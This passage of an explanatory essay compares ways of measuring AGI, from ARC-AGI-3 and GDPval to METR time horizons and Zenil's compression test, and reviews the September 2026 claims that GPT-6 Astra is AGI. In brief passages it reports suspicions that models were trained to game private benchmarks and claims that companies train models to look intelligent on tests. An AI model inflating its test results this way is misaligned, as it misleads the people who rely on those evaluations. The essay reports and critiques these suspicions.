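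Astra's efficiency score measures only moves. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they finished. The score also leaves out how much Astra had learned before the test, which Chollet's definition requires an evaluator to count. The foundation tries to control for this by making the private games unlike the public ones, so that earlier practice should help less.

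#### What private questions can't prevent

*ARC-AGI-3* also gives a reason to doubt that DeepMind's private questions would be enough. A company can have a model generate millions of puzzles of a known type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning. The model then needs little adaptability to solve the private puzzles. The foundation believes something like this happened with its first two tests, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are ARC's colors, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the color code.

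The same could happen to a private test of attention or metacognition if its format became well known. DeepMind's request for varied formats helps, but the ARC approach goes further by making the private tasks different from any public example. Even then, a developer could still have trained a model on many invented games in the style of ARC-AGI-3.

In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) raise another objection to profiles. They argue that AI systems reason well where their training covered the subject and a program could check the answers, while people's reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. They therefore find "jagged intelligence" an imprecise description. If they are right, a single score for reasoning would depend heavily on which subjects the evaluator chose. The same model would look strong at reasoning when tested on mathematics and weak when tested on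 some subject with no checkable answers.

They wrote this in January, when no model could play unfamiliar games well. Astra's results weaken their claim, because the games require little knowledge and had rules that were new to it. ARC Prize itself now describes Astra as meaningful progress toward generalization.

A faculty profile still covers much that ARC-AGI-3 leaves out, including language, social understanding and memory over days. The games require a kind of metacognitive control, since a player has to notice that its theory of the rules is wrong and drop it. But a player that takes many moves might have a bad theory, or a good theory and poor planning, and the move count doesn't show which. The player also never has to state how sure it is. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that real tasks, like the games, demand planning and adaptation in the face of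 novelty and ambiguity. That is plausible, but showing it would require comparing models' scores on the games with their results on real tasks.

### Measuring paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and the most direct way to apply that definition is to give AI systems jobs that people are paid to do. ARC Prize calls automating this work a useful goal but "an incorrect measure of intelligence". For an employer or a government, though, whether AI can do the work may matter more than how intelligent it is.

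In GDPval (2025), Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI collected 1,320 tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts in the same occupation compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. When the test came out, the experts judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the professional's on just under half of the tasks.

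The Remote Labor Index (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, in fields such as 3D design, architecture and video. Evaluators check whether the agent's result is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

These two results came out within weeks of each other, and they differ mostly because the tasks do. GDPval gives the model a clear request and the files it needs, and many of its tasks end in a document or spreadsheet. The Remote Labor Index projects are longer and often require several kinds of media. In autumn 2025, headlines saying that AI could do half of professional work and that it could do almost none could both have been true. Both figures are now too old to show what Astra could do.

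More recent figures come from narrower tests. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives OpenAI's reported scores for Astra as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer), 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks), and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

Work tests measure whether a system can combine its abilities well enough to produce work a client would accept. A system could be above the human median on all ten faculties and still deliver a file in the wrong format. But developers can't tell from a failed project what to fix. If a model's legal brief cites a case that doesn't exist, the model may lack legal knowledge, or it may have been unsure of the case and cited it anyway. A metacognition test could distinguish between these causes.

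### How long a task a model can finish

METR measures work by its length. It records or estimates how long skilled people take on each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt them. Success usually becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so METR fits an S-shaped curve:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs, β is the steepness of the curve and σ is the same function as in item response theory. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds on 50% of tasks. If h is 4 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds on 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. Someone who needs an 80% success rate can only give it tasks of up to about 48 minutes.

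The horizon is how long the task takes a person, not how long the model works. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. METR found that the horizon doubled every 89 days for models since 2024. In March, METR lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May, the UK AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter 80% horizon.

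METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its current tasks are long enough. METR does not appear to have published a time horizon for Astra.

A time horizon is useful to people who have to plan, because hours mean the same thing for every model. It also reflects the ability to keep small mistakes from ruining a long piece of work, which short tests miss. Suppose each step of a task has a 1% chance of an uncorrected mistake, and one such mistake spoils the result. The chance of finishing n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 50% after 69 steps. If the model learns to notice and fix half of these mistakes, the rate drops to 0.5%, and the chance of finishing falls to 50% only after 138 steps.

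Better error monitoring can therefore double a model's time horizon, but the horizon would also double if the model made half as many mistakes and never noticed any. The two models would be equally useful on METR's tasks, though only the first could warn its user when it failed to fix something. Separate tests of accuracy and error monitoring could distinguish them, but the time horizon can't.

### How DeepMind relates the two kinds of test

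Burnell and colleagues present their profile as a complement to tests of real work. They consider it "absolutely critical" to test a system on the actual workflows where a company plans to use it. In their view, tests of real work, such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, help with deployment decisions and with predicting economic effects. Cognitive tests help explain why a system fails and what its developers should improve.

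That division of labor assumes that faculty scores are related to failures at work, a link that Burnell and colleagues concede is unproven. Until researchers test it, a developer who raises a model's attention score can't be sure that the model will do any job better.

One way to test whether the faculties matter at work is to compare two models with similar average scores but different profiles, say one weak at metacognition and the other at planning. Comparing many models' profiles with their GDPval results would be less conclusive, because larger models tend to do better on everything. If the faculties matter, the first model should fail more often on jobs that require judging when to stop and ask, and the second on jobs with many dependent steps. If both fail on the same jobs, the profiles add no information about job performance beyond the average scores.

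### Zenil's test without a human standard

All these measures use people as the standard, which Zenil thinks is a mistake. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he points out that people reason badly in many ways and argues that a system that behaves like a person is not necessarily intelligent. This goes further than the objection that human faculties may not fit machines, because it would apply even if they did.

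The test that Zenil and his colleagues published in *Nature Communications* requires a system to find the rule behind some data and predict what comes next. Zenil connects the two tasks through compression. The sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 has a short description, "the squares of the whole numbers", and anyone who finds it can predict 36. A random sequence has no description shorter than itself, and nobody can predict its next number. Zenil also regards science as compression, since a theory of planetary motion replaces long tables of observations with a few rules.

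Zenil defines superintelligence as an ideal system that would find every pattern and fail to predict only what is truly random. No human can meet this definition. He tested leading language models, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, on abstraction, on working backward from data to a rule, and on short sequences. Some newer models did worse than their predecessors. He takes this as evidence that companies train models to look intelligent on tests designed around people.

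His explanation is possible, but a drop on one kind of test can have other causes. Companies may have stopped training for tasks like his, just as a student who gives up chess gets worse at it without becoming less intelligent. Zenil's account of ARC is also out of date. He describes a test in which a system continues a progression of pictures, which resembles the early puzzles but not ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 compares a system's efficiency with people's, but the system doesn't have to play as they do.

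Chollet and Zenil both use algorithmic information theory, which studies how short a program can be and still produce given data. They disagree about whether to measure machines against people. Chollet built human priors into ARC so that people and machines would start with similar knowledge and could be compared fairly. Zenil wants a scale that doesn't depend on what people are good at.

Zenil's approach has an advantage at the top of the scale. A cognitive profile can't distinguish two systems that both beat everyone in the human sample, but a compression test can, as long as there are patterns neither has found. At the lower end, the profile is more useful. Someone choosing an assistant needs to know whether it can follow a conversation or remember an instruction, and its ability to find short programs for number sequences gives little indication of either. The test also doesn't measure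 whether a system knows which of its predictions to trust, although an ideal predictor would have to recognize randomness.

### The AGI claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler reports that at the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was not unreasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun. Three days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" in a post that also mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia units used to train Astra. Brockman reposted it and added that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

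On September 10, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, compared the public evidence with the tests that researchers have proposed. It noted that neither Huang nor Brockman had given a definition, test or threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI.

Its comparison goes back to the imitation game, better known as the Turing test. It includes Nilsson's employment test, which measures whether a machine can do the jobs people are paid for, and the coffee test attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. It also covers games, scientific discovery, robotics and self-driving cars. The table below combines some of its findings with those of other sources.

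| Framework | What a system has to do | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | converse like a person | earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace test | create something its designers can't account for | earlier GPT models only |
| ARC-AGI-3 | learn new games as efficiently as people | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Marcus and Brundage's list | complete at least 8 of 10 hard tasks | one or two, by Marcus's estimate |
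| METR's time horizon | finish long tasks | none known |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI Score | master ten domains | none known |
| DeepMind's cognitive profile | match people on ten faculties | none known |

The AGI Society found evidence that Astra has several proposed parts of general intelligence, and noted that nobody had directly tested it on others. It also warned against giving Astra credit for other systems' work. If a company's systems can together do everything on a list, that does not show that any one of them can. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI published a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid motion. OpenAI attributed the proof to a more capable internal model and used Astra to formalize and check it.

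#### Critics and supporters

Astra got its most striking score on ARC Prize's test, but the foundation declined to call it AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, so even a perfect score covers only a small part of what a person can learn. The computer scientist Toby Walsh said in Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI. Rebecca Johnson, also quoted there, objected that the hype moved too quickly from results on particular tests to claims about an AGI era.

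The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that Huang had offered no definition and no evidence. He proposed using a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, on which eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* points out that the list is a proposal, not an accepted standard.

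Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* defends the label, although it says Huang's post sounded more like marketing than measurement. The consultancy accuses critics of moving the goalposts. Marcus co-wrote Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which asks for the abilities of an educated adult, yet in September he argued from a list that includes writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, which almost no educated adult can do. Forrester has a point about the list, but switching to the easier definition wouldn't show that Astra meets it, because nobody appears to have published Astra's score.

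Huang's claim deserves less weight than the others because his company sells AI chips. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* notes that he had made the claim before and had recently dismissed the term AGI as meaningless.

#### The missing profile

No faculty profile of Astra seems to exist, but some of its published results could fill in parts of one. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, which would give it a high rating for mathematics. Its ARC-AGI-3 score would count toward reasoning and learning.

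Other rows would stay empty, because none of the scores that the AGI Society quotes measures whether Astra can keep new knowledge after a session ends or whether its confidence matches its accuracy. GPT-5 got a zero for the first of these. Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, so it got more than two in five questions wrong or left them unanswered. That figure doesn't show how often it gave a wrong answer confidently, which a user would want to know.
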